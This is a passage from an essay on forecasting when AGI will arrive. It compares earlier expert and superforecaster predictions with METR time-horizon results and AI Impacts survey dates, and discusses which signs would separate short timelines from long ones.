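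At the time, Claude had needed 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, though it could have told a human player exactly what to do. Erdil said he saw no clear trend in such skills to extrapolate. This part of his case is weaker now that models complete much longer software tasks and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But his wider point about ordinary competence has held up better, because OpenAI's agents still often fail at short tasks in real work.

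Employers may also be slow to use what AI can do. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that, once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will take less than ten years before it actually does half of them. A forecaster who defines AGI by its visible effects on the economy could reasonably expect it most of a decade after it becomes technically possible.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's panellists also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5.

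On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the increase that experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. Their forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's older trend. At the pace since 2024, doubling every four months, it would have reached 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

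The experts may nevertheless turn out nearly right about the end of 2026, since 80,000 Hours still put September's best models at about three hours. They correctly predicted how far the measure would rise but not how suddenly. Their longer-term forecast looks more doubtful. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model will manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Even the old seven-month trend, extended from the May result, reaches that level in early 2027.

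In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI research and development, including scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark performance suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Erdil made similar mistakes. In November 2023 he expected models to take about twice as long as they did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also thought leading AI companies might earn $30–100 billion a year in ten years. Three years later, the leading developers together were earning about $100 billion. He considers the revenue error more important because revenue measures what customers will pay for.

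Erdil had shortened his estimate of how long it will take to build AI that can do any remote job from about 40 years to about 30. Barnett asked why, if all of Erdil's changes went in the same direction, he didn't adopt a much shorter timeline now, since a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to be sure he was biased.

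The AI Impacts surveys show a similar movement over a longer period:

| Year of survey | 50% date for every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The change is larger than it looks. If researchers in 2016 had thought AGI equally likely to arrive in any given year if it hadn't already, and had learned nothing new by 2024, they would still have put it 45 years away, in 2069. They said 2042, 27 years earlier. But the date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve in the following year, when ChatGPT became popular. One big surprise doesn't show that researchers consistently underestimate the pace of progress, though it does show that their earlier date was unreliable.

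People have also been too optimistic, for example about GPT-4.5, self-driving cars and how soon language models would give science new concepts. Forecasters have mostly underestimated test scores and revenue, while overoptimistic forecasts have often been about original science or reliable work in the physical world. This is roughly what we would expect if models improve fastest where developers can check the answers.

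The record partly supports Nesov. Forecasters knew that models would get better at programming and mathematics, so the character of these advances wasn't completely unspecified. But they often got the timing wrong by a factor of two, sometimes for advances only months away. These errors give little reason to trust anyone's date for AGI to within a decade.

### Signs that would separate short timelines from long ones

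A useful sign is something that people with short and long timelines expect with very different probabilities. Take two people who are each equally unsure which side is right, and two possible signs with invented probabilities:

| Sign by the end of 2028 | If timelines are short | If timelines are long | Chance of short timelines if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
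| A model as good as those of early 2025, trained on 1,000 times less data | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Both sides mostly expect the first sign, so seeing it would hardly persuade anyone, but its absence would be evidence against short timelines. The second would be very persuasive, though its absence wouldn't mean much. People who watch only METR's chart will therefore learn a lot if progress stops and rather little if it continues.

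The AI Futures Project proposes a sign from inside the companies, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company will actually face that choice, so outsiders would have to rely on what its staff say. A related proposal is to ask whether AI has made a company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. Even this might not settle the argument, because someone who thinks that computing power and good ideas limit research could accept that the labour had sped up that much and still expect AGI to need a breakthrough.

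Sceptics have suggested watching whether models gain as much as people do from extra time. A person can make progress on a hard problem for months because each day's work builds on the last. If models did the same on problems unlike any in their training, that would be strong evidence against the view that they only recombine what they have seen. If they kept stalling after a few days while their scores on short tasks rose, that would support the view.

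Signs that ask "has AI done this yet?" can stay at "no" during years of real improvement. Suppose the first model in a series is four standard deviations below the average person at some skill, and each new model gains one. The models would then be better than 0.003%, 0.1%, 2%, 16% and 50% of people. An observer waiting for something impressive would see almost nothing for three generations, then a sudden leap, even though each new model improved by the same amount. Tests with many levels of difficulty would show the improvement much earlier. They would also show if there was no improvement, as some sceptics believed about models' ability to work independently.

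The public may see some of these signs late or not at all. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. If that happens, a year with few major public releases would be weak evidence that progress from recent methods was ending, and outside forecasters would have to estimate the date of AGI without seeing the best models.
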